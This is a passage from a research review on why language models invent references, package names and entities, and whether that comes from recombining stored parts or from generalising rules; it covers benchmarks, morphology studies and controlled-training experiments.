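If the link is real, it rules out a model that draws each name separately, but not the composition account, which allows stored pairs. "Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen" may be such a pair. Generalisation could also produce a link if a model had learned that fictional research partners tend to be a woman and a man with surnames from different parts of the world, but such a model would produce many different couples, and these models return to the same one. Claude Opus 4 also produced a trio, with Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo as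 the third member, in 20% of its responses to the three-person prompts, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 never did. The two models have the same date in their version names and probably learned much the same regularities about fiction, so a stored group of names is the more natural explanation.

The three digits of the library labels depend on each other, even though any two of them are independent. Across the 100 valid labels, each of the 100 possible combinations of any two digits occurs exactly once, so the total correlation of any two digits is zero. But each valid label has a probability of 1/100, and the product of the three separate probabilities is 1/1,000, so the three digits together have a total correlation of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A model could not reproduce this dependence from pairs of digits alone, but it could by memorising whole labels, so a test for a learned rule has to use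 labels that were missing from the training data.

The default names may have begun as combinations. Brzozowski and Chung mention the newsletter writer Max Read's suggestion that Elara Voss comes from two video-game characters, Elara Dorne in *Star Wars: The Old Republic* and Lilian Voss in *World of Warcraft*. This is a conjecture, and checking it would require searching the training text. The Claude names also share parts across versions. An earlier default was Elena Rodriguez, and Sarah Chen appears alongside Marcus Chen. A model could therefore have combined a first name and a surname once and then stored the result.

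The couple had almost disappeared from the 2026 versions of Claude. Brzozowski and Chung attribute this to deliberate suppression, but new training data could have had the same effect.

### Invented software packages

Programmers build software out of packages, which they download by name from public registries. An invented package is easier to check for than an invented person, because looking up the name in the registry settles whether it exists. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, studied the non-existent packages that models recommend when they write code. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), which extends the work to the programming language Rust, notes that earlier studies found that the rate of invention varied by model, model size and language.

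Spracklen and colleagues also compared the invented names with real ones using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one name into another. The made-up name "numpi", for example, is at distance 1 from the real package "numpy". According to a summary by the security company Socket, 13% of the invented names were simple typos of this kind and 38% were moderately similar to a real name. That leaves about half with little resemblance to any single package.

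The typos are probably misrecall, but edit distance from real names doesn't show whether the other names come from composition or generalisation. Suppose a model invents "pandas-plotly" by joining the names of two real Python packages, pandas and plotly. This is a clear case of composition, but the result is seven edits away from either source, so it could easily count as dissimilar. Generalisation can also produce a name that is close to a real one. Many add-ons for the web framework Django have names that start with "django-", so a new name formed by that rule may be close to an existing one simply because both follow it. To compare the accounts, a researcher would have to split the names into meaningful parts and find out which parts already occur together in real packages.

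Repetition is more revealing. Slashdot's report on the study describes invented names that came up in more than one run, and quotes the conclusion that most of them are "repeatable artifacts" of how models respond to certain prompts. There is agreement between models as well. *Slopsquatting Is Not Over* (2026), an article from the security company Secure.com, describes a replication with five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All five invented the same 127 package names. (Slopsquatting is the practice of registering a name that models invent and putting malicious code there. In April, 53 of the 127 were still free.)

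Chance can't explain that much agreement. Suppose there are a million plausible package names and each of the five models picks 10,000 of them at random. A given name has a 1% chance of being on each model's list, so it has a one in ten billion chance of being on all five. Among the million names, we would expect 0.0001 to be on all five lists.

The models' agreement must therefore have a shared cause, but there are several candidates. The models may have learned the same naming conventions and applied them to the same prompts, which is generalisation. Or they may have stored the same common parts and joined the most probable ones, which is composition. Or the invented names may have appeared in the training text of all five models, perhaps in code that older models wrote, which would make this copying. The agreement is evidence against random assembly but doesn't favour any of these explanations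 over the others.

Some apparently invented packages may be real. Python comes with a standard library of modules that programmers don't need to download, so a model can recommend a real module that has no entry in the registry. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured this effect in eight models. The share of invented Python packages was 32.3% when standard modules counted as inventions and 24.7% when they didn't, so nearly a quarter of the apparent inventions were real. Checking for standard modules is especially important in a list of names that several models share, because every model has learned the well-known modules.

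### Inventions as hypotheses

Some people see inventions as guesses about what could exist. *Position: Reframing Hallucination*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that penalising every departure from known facts discourages the exploration that discovery requires. It distinguishes noise, which is inconsistent with the facts, from outputs that are factually new. The paper pictures established knowledge as a surface inside a higher-dimensional space. In this picture, a valuable hallucination follows a geodesic, or shortest path, through the larger space and looks like an error only when we project it onto the surface.

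The library labels are the most favourable case for this view. If a model that has learned the addition rule writes 4-7-1 and the catalogue doesn't list that label, a librarian will mark it as invented, even though the model correctly inferred that it is valid. Similarly, an invented paper's title might describe a result that nobody has published but that a competent researcher would find.

The rest of such a reference would still be false, since the named authors didn't write the paper and the journal didn't publish it. A title can also sound promising without being a good guess. To show that invented titles are hypotheses, someone would have to show that their claims are true more often than claims put together from the same field's keywords, and a geometric picture can't show that.

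Khaliq's forum essay of November 2025 does try to provide evidence. Its argument is that models recombine known elements in fields with a large literature, which the essay calls interpolation, and infer papers that should exist in fields with a small one, which it calls abductive extrapolation. The models wrote essays on two subjects. Predictive coding, a theory of how the brain anticipates its sensory input, has thousands of papers. Grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data, had about five foundational papers by the essay's count. The plan was to check every citation, and then have independent coders sort the false ones into interpolations and extrapolations. These are the results for the eight trials, with the number of invalid citations worked out from the percentages in the essay:

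| Trial | Subject | Citations | Invalid citations | "Extrapolations" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P01 | Grokking | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| P02 | Predictive coding | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| P03 | Grokking | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| P04 | Grokking | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| P05 | Predictive coding | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| P06 | Grokking | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| P07 | Predictive coding | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| P08 | Predictive coding | 15 | 1 | 0 |

In seven of the eight trials, the number of extrapolations equals the number of invalid citations and the number of interpolations equals the number of valid ones, although the essay defines an interpolation as a citation with incorrect details. The results therefore don't sort the false citations into two kinds. "Extrapolation" here just means an invalid citation, so the finding that models extrapolate more about grokking shows only that they got more citations wrong on that topic.

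The definition of extrapolation also changes. At first it is a plausible, coherent paper that extends existing theory, but in the instructions for coders it is a "novel or implausible" reference, such as one by an author who has never published in the field. An incoherent invention would count as extrapolation under the second definition, so the count can't show that the inventions were coherent. The coherence scores can't show this either. Trials with no false citations also received scores of 4.5 to 5 out of 5, so the scores can't be for the inventions alone.

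The sample also has problems. The plan called for at least 24 essays, and data collection ended after the pattern seemed clear. One of the models had already spent two weeks working on a grokking paper. The essay also quotes a model's explanation that its citations "were not invented arbitrarily", but a model can write a sensible explanation that doesn't match how it produced the output.

The raw counts are still of some use. In the essays on grokking, 12 of 28 citations were invalid, compared with 5 of 54 in those on predictive coding. This agrees with the much larger study by Smith and colleagues, in which models also did worse on topics with fewer publications. Both accounts predict this pattern, because a model that can't recall a reference has to produce something else, whether by joining parts or by following a rule.

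## Experiments that give models made-up names

When researchers collect references or package names that a model has invented, they don't control what it invents and usually can't tell which parts it started from. They can instead make up a name themselves, give it to a model and study the response. Most such experiments measure whether models decline to answer. Others use made-up words or categories to test whether a learner follows a rule or relies on resemblance to examples, which is more directly relevant to the composition and generalisation accounts.

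### How models treat recombined names

*PhantomBench* contains 62,411 names made from pieces of real ones. To make a new term, a program replaces half of the words in a real one, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". It then searches for each new name in Dolma, a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, books, code and academic papers, and discards any name that occurs there. A few names of real things may remain, since Dolma contains nothing written after 2023.

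Some of the questions ask whether the named thing exists, and others ask for its meaning, date or place. A second language model judges whether each answer abstains, for example by expressing doubt or asking for context. Every other answer counts as a hallucination. *PhantomBench* reports these rates, with the averages for date and place worked out from its results for each model:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
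|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six open models | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (sample of terms) | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (sample of entities) | 29.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 36.2% |

Questions about meaning, date and place all assume that the thing exists, which may discourage a model from denying it. But this can't fully explain the high rate for meaning, because a question about a date makes the same assumption. The way the program makes the names probably also contributes, since someone who has never heard of "hemophilia lymphoma", one of the made-up terms, can guess a meaning from the two words but has no basis for guessing a date.

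A program composed all the names, so the rates measure how models treat recombined names, not how they invent names. A model could accept every name it is given and still use rules to invent its own.

The answers sometimes contain inventions that the program didn't supply. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave it a second name, the "North Tarrytown train disaster". These details would be better evidence of how models invent, but the benchmark records only whether the model abstained. In a sample of 64 abstentions, 11 still made false claims about something related.

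Models also respond to made-up names much as they do to rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, the abstention rate for made-up names correlated at 0.76 with the rate for rare real names, but at only 0.32 with the rate for common ones. Abstention therefore doesn't show that a model can distinguish a recombined name from a real one it has barely encountered.

A smaller test varies how realistic the names are. Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, made up 200 names for bacteria, in four sets of 50:

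| Recipe | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Blue Apple |
| Two Latin words | Corpus magnum |
| Real genus, made-up species | Escherichia phantasmus |
| Made-up genus, real species name | Pseudobacterium coli |

They asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each name. The best models rated it as intermediate or extensive in at most 0.5% of their answers, and the weakest did so in about 65%. These figures measure only the models' self-ratings, since the models didn't have to describe the bacteria. The figures also combine all four sets, so they don't show whether models gave these ratings more often to realistic names.

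The last two recipes could help to separate the accounts if models had to describe the bacteria. Most species in the genus *Bacillus* form spores, so a model that describes a made-up *Bacillus* species as spore-forming may be applying that regularity. *Bacillus subtilis* also forms spores, but "subtilis" just means slender. If a model described a made-up genus with the species name "subtilis" as spore-forming, it would more likely be repeating a stored association.

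### Models that answer one another's invented questions

In *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), 13 models wrote multiple-choice questions about concepts they had made up, and marked one of the four options as correct. All 13 models then answered the questions in new sessions. On average, they chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In another version, the writing model first wrote a textbook paragraph about its concept and based the question on that. The answering models chose the marked option 86% of the time without seeing the paragraph.

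Some of this success comes from clues in the options. With most of the writing models, the correct option was the longest in over half of the questions based on a paragraph. But always choosing the longest option would not reach 86%. Three researchers who guessed the answers to 340 questions also did much worse than the models.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that the models agree because they share training data, though shared regularities could also explain it. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well before their chat training as after it, so chat training isn't necessary to do well. Most older models, including GPT-2 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, scored at or just above chance. They may just have been bad at answering multiple-choice questions, which a control set of easy questions about real things would reveal.

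Even if the training data are the cause, either account could be correct, as with the 127 package names that five newer models all invented. Suppose a question is about a made-up "thermal lag principle", and the intended answer is that temperature responds to heat after a delay. A model could choose this answer because it has learned how physicists name principles, or because "lag" and "delay" often occur together. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need wrong options that combine words that often occur together but break a rule that real concepts of that kind obey, just as 2-5-8 was an invalid library label made of familiar pairs.

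Zhou and colleagues asked models for fiction, and it isn't clear that models invent things the same way when nobody has asked them to. According to *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026), researchers had not tested this directly because they measured imagination and hallucination on different outputs. The paper's benchmark, Whiteboard, scores both in the same responses from 79 models.

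### What models write when their knowledge runs out

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, gave models tasks that they could not complete correctly. One prompt began a list of 25 manga (Japanese comics) drawn by Haru Tanemura, who is not a known manga artist. Models filled such lists by repeating earlier items exactly, varying an earlier item slightly, or inventing new ones.

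Stronger models invented more answers. In the Pythia models, all trained on the same data, invented answers about made-up people rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, while repetition fell. None of the Pythia models abstained. On real topics, a single model made the same shift from repetition to invention during training.

A model can repeat an item using only the text already on the page, but it must learn something about a domain before it can invent plausible entities in it, such as new manga titles. It could learn either a set of parts or a regularity. Ivgi and colleagues also looked for passages the models had copied word for word from their training text, and found none. The intermediate behaviour, slight variation, resembles the eight references in which Llama 3.2 1B cited one real political science book with different years.

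Later models decline much more often than Pythia did. Llama 3.1 8B abstained in about 93% of its answers in *PhantomBench*, and the best models in the bacteria test almost never claimed detailed knowledge of a made-up name. The comparison is rough, because a prompt that starts a list of 25 items gives a model little opportunity to decline.

Larger models sometimes hallucinate more than smaller ones. When asked in *PhantomBench* what made-up terms meant, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 hallucinated in 51% of its answers, and the 8-billion-parameter version in 26%. Qwen 3 improved up to 14 billion parameters but got worse at 32 billion. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

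Whether a model declines to answer depends partly on how familiar the name is to it, so a lower hallucination rate doesn't show that the model invents things differently when it does answer.

### Rules and analogy

A model might also invent things by analogy, comparing a new case with whole stored examples and doing what the most similar ones do. This differs from composition, because the model uses more than separate parts and pairs, and from applying a general rule.

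Analogy fails on the library labels, where the third digit is the last digit of the sum of the first two. If training leaves out 4-7-1, the most similar labels are those with the same first or second digit, such as 4-6-0 and 5-7-2. None of them ends in 1, so a model that copies its last digit from one of them will get it wrong.

In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024), Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues studied how English adjectives become nouns. Adjectives ending in "-able" usually take "-ity", as in "availability", and those ending in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness". For these regular patterns, rules and analogy predict the same nouns. Adjectives ending in "-ive" and "-ous" vary more, so the predictions can differ.

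The language model was GPT-J, whose training text is public. Hofmann and colleagues fitted two simpler models from cognitive science to the same text. The rule-based model derives rules from pairs of words and applies the most reliable rule that matches. The analogical model stores every example, adds up the new word's similarity to the examples with each noun ending and chooses the ending with the higher total. The researchers ran both models in two versions, one that counts each distinct word once and one that counts every occurrence. They then made up 50 adjectives for each of the four adjective endings and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the training text.

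One of these adjectives was "pepulative". The possible nouns are "pepulativity" and "pepulativeness".

1. Both versions of the rule-based model have a rule that adds "-ity" after "-tive". It is the most reliable of the rules that match, so they choose "pepulativity".

2. The analogical model gives each ending this score:

   score = Σ similarity(pepulative, w) × n(w)

The sum runs over the stored adjectives w whose noun has that ending. If the model counts each distinct word once, n(w) is always 1. Of the adjectives that end in "-lative", 88 have nouns in "-ity" and 27 have nouns in "-ness", so "pepulativity" again has the higher score.

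3. If the model counts every occurrence, n(w) is the number of times the noun occurs. "Manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times. Suppose the similarity between "pepulative" and "manipulative" is 0.5. "Manipulative" then adds 772 to the score for "-ness" and only 13 to the score for "-ity", whereas it added 0.5 to each when the model counted distinct words. Many other close neighbours also have frequent nouns in "-ness", so this version chooses "pepulativeness".

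4. For GPT-J, Hofmann and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of the tokens that make up each noun (in practice, they added the logarithms) and compared the results. GPT-J preferred "pepulativeness", which matches only the analogical model that counts occurrences.

That model also matched GPT-J best overall, but not by much. For adjectives in "-ous", it agreed with GPT-J 70.3% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the better rule-based version. For "-ive", the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%. With 50 words for each ending, the gap is about two words for "-ous" and one for "-ive", and the "-ive" gap was not statistically significant. For the two regular endings, the models agreed with GPT-J equally often.

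A test on real words provides stronger evidence. Hofmann and colleagues took adjectives that had only one of the two nouns in the training text and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun to the missing one. The preference was stronger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred at most ten times. This held for all ten endings, including the most regular, and for all 12 prompts. If GPT-J simply applied a rule to the regular endings, the noun's frequency should not matter.

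Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J doesn't use rules for any of these endings. Their evidence counts against a model that has only rules, but a model that learned a rule and also remembered common words would still prefer frequent nouns more strongly than rare ones. They found that frequency mattered most for endings with mixed patterns, which this combination could explain too, because remembering words helps more where the rule is less reliable.

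On the two variable endings, GPT-4's choices also best matched the analogical model that counts occurrences, while people's choices best matched one that counts distinct words. GPT-4 agreed with people on these endings less often than GPT-J did. Common examples therefore seem to influence language models more than they influence people. If the same is true of titles, an invented title may resemble those of a few famous papers even where most titles in the field follow a different pattern.

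### The partial-exposure test

With English words, researchers have to work with whatever pattern the language happens to have. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, avoid this by using artificial categories. In their example, green objects are called "dax" and purple objects are called "fep", and shape is irrelevant. The learner trains on one of two sets of examples and then has to name a green circle:

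| Condition | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) |

In the zero-shot condition, the learner has never seen a circle. The green circle has the same colour as the dax and nothing in common with the fep, so the learner would call it "dax" whether it used rules or analogy.

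In the partial-exposure condition, a learner that uses rules can infer that shape doesn't matter, because both a diamond and a circle are feps. It therefore uses colour and calls the green circle a "dax". The green circle shares one feature with the green diamond and one with the purple circle, so similarity doesn't favour either name, and a learner that relies on it will be right about half the time.

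The difference in accuracy between the two conditions measures how much a learner relies on examples. A learner that always uses the colour rule scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that relies purely on similarity scores about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The extra purple circle makes the similarity-based learner less accurate, even though the circle is labelled correctly.

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried the test on points in a plane. Linear classifiers, which can only draw a straight boundary, scored close to zero, while Gaussian processes, which base their answers on similarity to the training points, scored high. Neural networks scored in between, and larger networks relied more on examples.

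*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) applied the test to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They followed the rule completely when they had learned the examples in training, but relied entirely on similarity when the examples appeared in the prompt. Pretraining on sequences that required rules could overcome this reliance on similarity.

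A model that invents a reference with no document in its context has to rely mostly on what it learned in training, so the transformer result suggests that it follows rules. Hofmann and colleagues' result suggests the opposite, since GPT-J had also learned its words in training. The two results are compatible, because colour predicts the artificial names perfectly, while no simple rule covers nouns formed from "-ive" adjectives. How a model generalises may therefore depend on whether the domain has a clear rule to learn. In a reference, a volume number that follows from the year is more like the artificial names, while the wording of a title is more like the English nouns.

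### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

A model that always behaves as a rule predicts may still not represent the rule in any general form. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. A systematic system that can handle "John loves Mary" can also handle "Mary loves John". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that people have this ability because their mental representations have a matching structure. Most tests of neural networks examine only their behaviour.

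A test may also be easier than it looks. In SCAN, a well-known test, a model translates commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions. One version tests the model on a random share of the commands, which are left out of training. Vegner and colleagues suspect that training on even 2% of the commands would show a model every simple command in every position, so it would only have to rearrange familiar pieces. Similarly, some animals that seemed to understand "same" and "different" were responding to how varied a set of objects was.

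A failure is also ambiguous, because one part of a model may represent the structure correctly and systematically while a later part fails to use it when answering.

The library labels show how a model could pass a fair test without a general representation of the rule. Suppose a model completes 4-7 with a 1, although 4-7-1 was missing from its training data. It may have a single procedure that adds any two digits, or it may have learned ten separate rules, one for each first digit, such as "after a 4, the last digit is four steps on from the second". Nine labels that begin with 4 would be enough to learn that rule, even if nothing in the model connected it with the rule for labels that begin with 5. Both versions go beyond stored parts and pairs and complete all 100 labels correctly. A researcher would have to examine the model's internal states to find out which one it uses.

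## Experiments that control what a model was trained on

Outsiders usually can't check whether a test case was missing from a model's training data. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes up names letter by letter and discards any that match real entities, but acknowledges that this can't guarantee the names were absent from the models' training data. Public training data only partly solves the problem. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) studies the Pythia models, whose training text anyone can search, but it uses too many made-up names to check them all. In samples, the made-up entities typically occurred between zero and two times, depending on the type of fact, and the real ones between 112 and 1,989 times.

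Controlled training gives the most direct evidence of how a model gets beyond its data, because the experimenter writes the training text and knows which parts, pairs and rules it contains. Training a model from scratch gives complete control, but the model is usually small. If the experimenter instead fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further on new text, they control the new facts but not what the model had already learned.

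### Conclusions that no training text stated

In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses facts from its training text that aren't in the prompt to reach a conclusion that the training text never stated. In the 2023 experiment that introduced the term, researchers trained a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot called Pangolin, including the fact that it speaks German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

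*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this ability produces both correct and false conclusions. Suppose a model learns that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. It can reasonably infer that Raul speaks French. If it learns instead that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, the same step would lead it to conclude that Raul codes in Java, which doesn't follow because living in Paris has nothing to do with programming languages.

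Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100 fictitious names, in five groups of 20. Each group had its own fact and implication, such as a city and a language. The training text gave the fact for all 20 people in a group but the implication for only four, and the models had to supply it for the other 16. In one version, each city was paired with the language actually spoken there. In another, the languages were swapped, so that people in Paris spoke Mandarin. Three more versions used arbitrary pairings, such as country of birth with programming language.

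The model ranked the ten possible answers (five facts and five implications) by probability, and the score is the average position of the expected answer, counting from 0. A model that ranked the five languages first, but in random order, would score about 2.

| Model | City and real language | City and swapped language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
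|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Of the 20 scores for false or arbitrary pairings, 17 are better than 2 and ten are below 1, so four examples were often enough for a model to extend a meaningless pairing to new people. The scores close to 2 are weak evidence, though, because Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and pairing and reported the one with the best test score. The near-perfect scores for real languages are also less impressive than they look, because the models had already learned which language people speak in Paris and could have answered without the four examples.

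A second test used the names of 500 real people and paired ten birthplaces at random with ten sports. Guessing among the sports would score 4.5, and the models scored between 0.68 and 3.30. (Llama 3's score of 2.29 has a standard error of 4.26, so it means little.)

"Hallucination" has an unusual sense here. Every case in the training text fit the pairing, so a person who knew nothing else might well guess that Raul codes in Java too. The conclusion is false in reality, but nothing in the training text indicated that.

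### Why a transformer extends the pairing

To find out why this happens, Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a symbolic version of the task. This version had 80 subjects in 20 groups of four, and the training data gave the implication for only one subject in each group.

When a transformer attends to a token, its value matrix extracts information from the token and its output matrix turns that information into scores for the possible next tokens. Theorists often simplify the mathematics by multiplying the two into a single matrix that does the same job. Huang and colleagues trained both versions. Both can represent the same functions, and both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices got the missing implications right.

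The difference comes from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps. When many settings of the weights fit the data, it tends towards one in which the weights are small, as measured by the sum of their squares. A simplified example shows why this matters. The table gives the strength of the connection between each person and each answer, and the training data settle everything except x:

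| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Java | 1 | x |

1. With merged matrices, the four entries are themselves the weights. The sum of their squares is 3 + x², which is smallest when x = 0. The model learns no connection between Raul and Java.

2. With separate matrices, each entry is a product of a number for the person and a number for the answer, or a sum of several such products. If x = 1, a single number for each is enough, and all four numbers can be 1. The sum of their squares is 4.

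3. If x = 0, the separate version needs two numbers for each person and each answer, and the smallest possible sum of squares is 2√5, or about 4.47. Training therefore favours x = 1, which connects Raul with Java.

The merged version minimises the Frobenius norm of the table, and the separate version minimises its nuclear norm, which is lower for tables with few independent patterns. In the solution with x = 1, Alice and Raul have the same representation, so whatever the model learns about Alice's programming also applies to Raul.

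Huang and colleagues also proved how strong the effect must be. The margin of an answer is the gap between its score and that of a wrong answer. If all the answers in the training data have a margin of at least 1, then under certain regularity conditions the margin of a missing implication is at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

where m_train is the number of people in each group whose implication the model saw and m_test is the number whose implication it didn't see. With four and 16, as in the fine-tuning experiment, this is √(4/16) = 0.5. Even one example gives a margin above zero. With merged matrices, the right implication has no margin at all over the other implications, so the model can only guess among them.

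This is generalisation in a limited sense. "Raul" and "Java" never occurred together in training, so the model has gone beyond its stored pairs, but it has only learned that one value goes with another. The same one-layer model could not learn the addition rule behind the library labels, because it scores each answer by adding a contribution from each token. In the ten labels that begin with a 4, each digit from 0 to 9 is the correct last digit once. If we add one to each correct digit, counting 9 plus one as 0, we get ten wrong answers that also use each digit once. The 4 therefore contributes the same total to the correct answers as to the wrong ones. The same is true of every other first digit and every second digit, so the total scores over all 100 labels are equal, and the correct answer can't outscore the wrong one every time. A constraint that involves several parts at once needs a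 more complex model.

### True and false answers from one mechanism

The formula for the margin does not depend on whether the fact and the implication are really connected. The one-layer model produces "Raul speaks French" and "Raul codes in Java" by the same computation, so we can't use an output's truth to identify the mechanism that produced it.

In an invented reference, recombining stored associations can supply a correct volume number, and generalising from a regularity that usually holds, such as two people publishing together on a topic, can supply a false co-author. We therefore can't tell from a detail's accuracy alone whether the model recombined or generalised.

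The argument is less secure for large models, because the fine-tuning experiment measured only their outputs. Peng, An and colleagues (2025) provide more evidence in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, a study of Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They put 10,000 different words in place of X in "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of", and recorded the models' scores for each city and country. They used half of the words to fit a linear map that predicts the country scores from the city scores, then tested it on the other half.

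The linear map linked Paris with France, and new knowledge about Paris carried over to the right country. But the map linked Indianapolis more strongly with India than with the USA. When Peng and colleagues taught a model that someone lived in Indianapolis, the model also became more likely to place that person in India. They attribute the map mainly to how models represent words. The similar spelling of "Indianapolis" and "India" may explain the error, although that is a guess.

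An answer that looks like a careful deduction may also have a simple cause. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on several tasks that earlier researchers had used to demonstrate out-of-context reasoning. In one, the training text gave the distances and directions between "City 12345" and various real cities, and the model had to name the city that the label stood for. In another, the model was trained to always choose the risky option, then had to describe its own attitude to risk.

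Fine-tuning added nearly the same vector, up to its sign, to the model's activations whatever text the model was reading, even a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Wang and colleagues then trained a single steering vector directly, without the rest of the fine-tuning, and it worked at least as well on both tasks. They suggest that the model already represents concepts such as Tokyo or risk-taking, and that training finds a vector that pushes the model towards the relevant one. If so, the distances are combined during training, and when the model later names the city, it may only be using a concept it already had under a new label.

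### Confident errors about people the model never met

Raul was in the training data, but Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, also tested models on people who weren't. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of imaginary people, 64,000 in the standard version. Each person had a full name and six attributes, including a university, an employer and a place of birth. The researchers chose the attributes at random, so no fact could be worked out from another or from the name. They tested the models on new wordings of each fact, so memorising sentences didn't help.

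Learning went through three stages:

1. The model learned the overall distribution of each attribute. When it had to predict a university, it gave each of the 200 on the list about the same probability, whoever the person was.

2. Its performance then stopped improving, for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During this plateau, the model developed the attention patterns that carry information from a name to the place where it predicts an attribute. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed this stage, the plateau disappeared.

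3. The model learned which attributes belonged to which person.

In the second stage, the model has learned the distribution of attributes but nothing about individuals, and its predictions about people who weren't in its training data are as good as they can be. As soon as it starts to learn about individuals, it also starts to make confident errors about these unseen people.

We can see these errors in the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. A model that gives each of 200 universities a probability of 1/200 has a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3. If it gives one university 50% and divides the rest equally, but has no information about the person, the university it favours will be right only once in 200 times, and its average loss rises to about 6.0. Zucchet and colleagues tested 16,000 people kept out of training and found that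 the loss rose above that of a model with no knowledge of individuals shortly after the plateau ended.

These confident false answers can't come from a real regularity, because the researchers put no rule in the data that links names with universities. They most likely come from stored associations, perhaps with people who share part of the name. Zucchet and colleagues leave open which people in the training data influence the answers about strangers. One could check whether the university the model gives for a stranger is unusually common among people in the training data with the same surname.

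Training has no way to correct this overconfidence, since the strangers never appear in it. That also explains why the result is compatible with the theory that pretrained models are roughly calibrated, which concerns only the kinds of questions that occur in the training distribution. The models were less confident about strangers than about people they knew, so the errors are partly detectable. Zucchet and colleagues describe this part of their work as preliminary. (They also found that fine-tuning on new people quickly damages what a model knows about the old ones, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes related findings on facts that were new to a model.)

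The type of error can change as training continues. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch to find paths through networks of points whose valid links were all known. Early in training, when a prompt listed only some of the links, the models often used others that existed in the full network. Later, in tasks without such a list, they began to skip steps. If the valid path runs from David to John to Kim, for example, a model may go directly from David to Kim. This false link combines two true ones, which is closer to composition than to a rule.

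### Two routes to a correct answer

Correct outputs can also have more than one source within the same model. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese. In the 80,000 training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In the test sentences, such phrases described indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", or subjects, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup". A second task was to turn the same sort of sentences into logical formulas.

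Linguists call a solution to this problem compositional if it builds the meaning of a sentence from its words and its grammatical structure. A model that does this is following a general rule, so it belongs with the generalisation account, even though the word "compositional" can suggest recombination.

Kumon and Yanaka also looked for a subnetwork that does better than the whole model. They kept the model's weights as they were but trained a mask that switched some of them off, using part of the test sentences for this and the rest to measure accuracy:

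| Task | Network | Phrase describes indirect object | Phrase describes subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Whole | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Translation | Subnetwork | 91.4% | 57.0% |
| Logical formulas | Whole | 55.3% | 0.1% |
| Logical formulas | Subnetwork | 91.2% | 12.4% |

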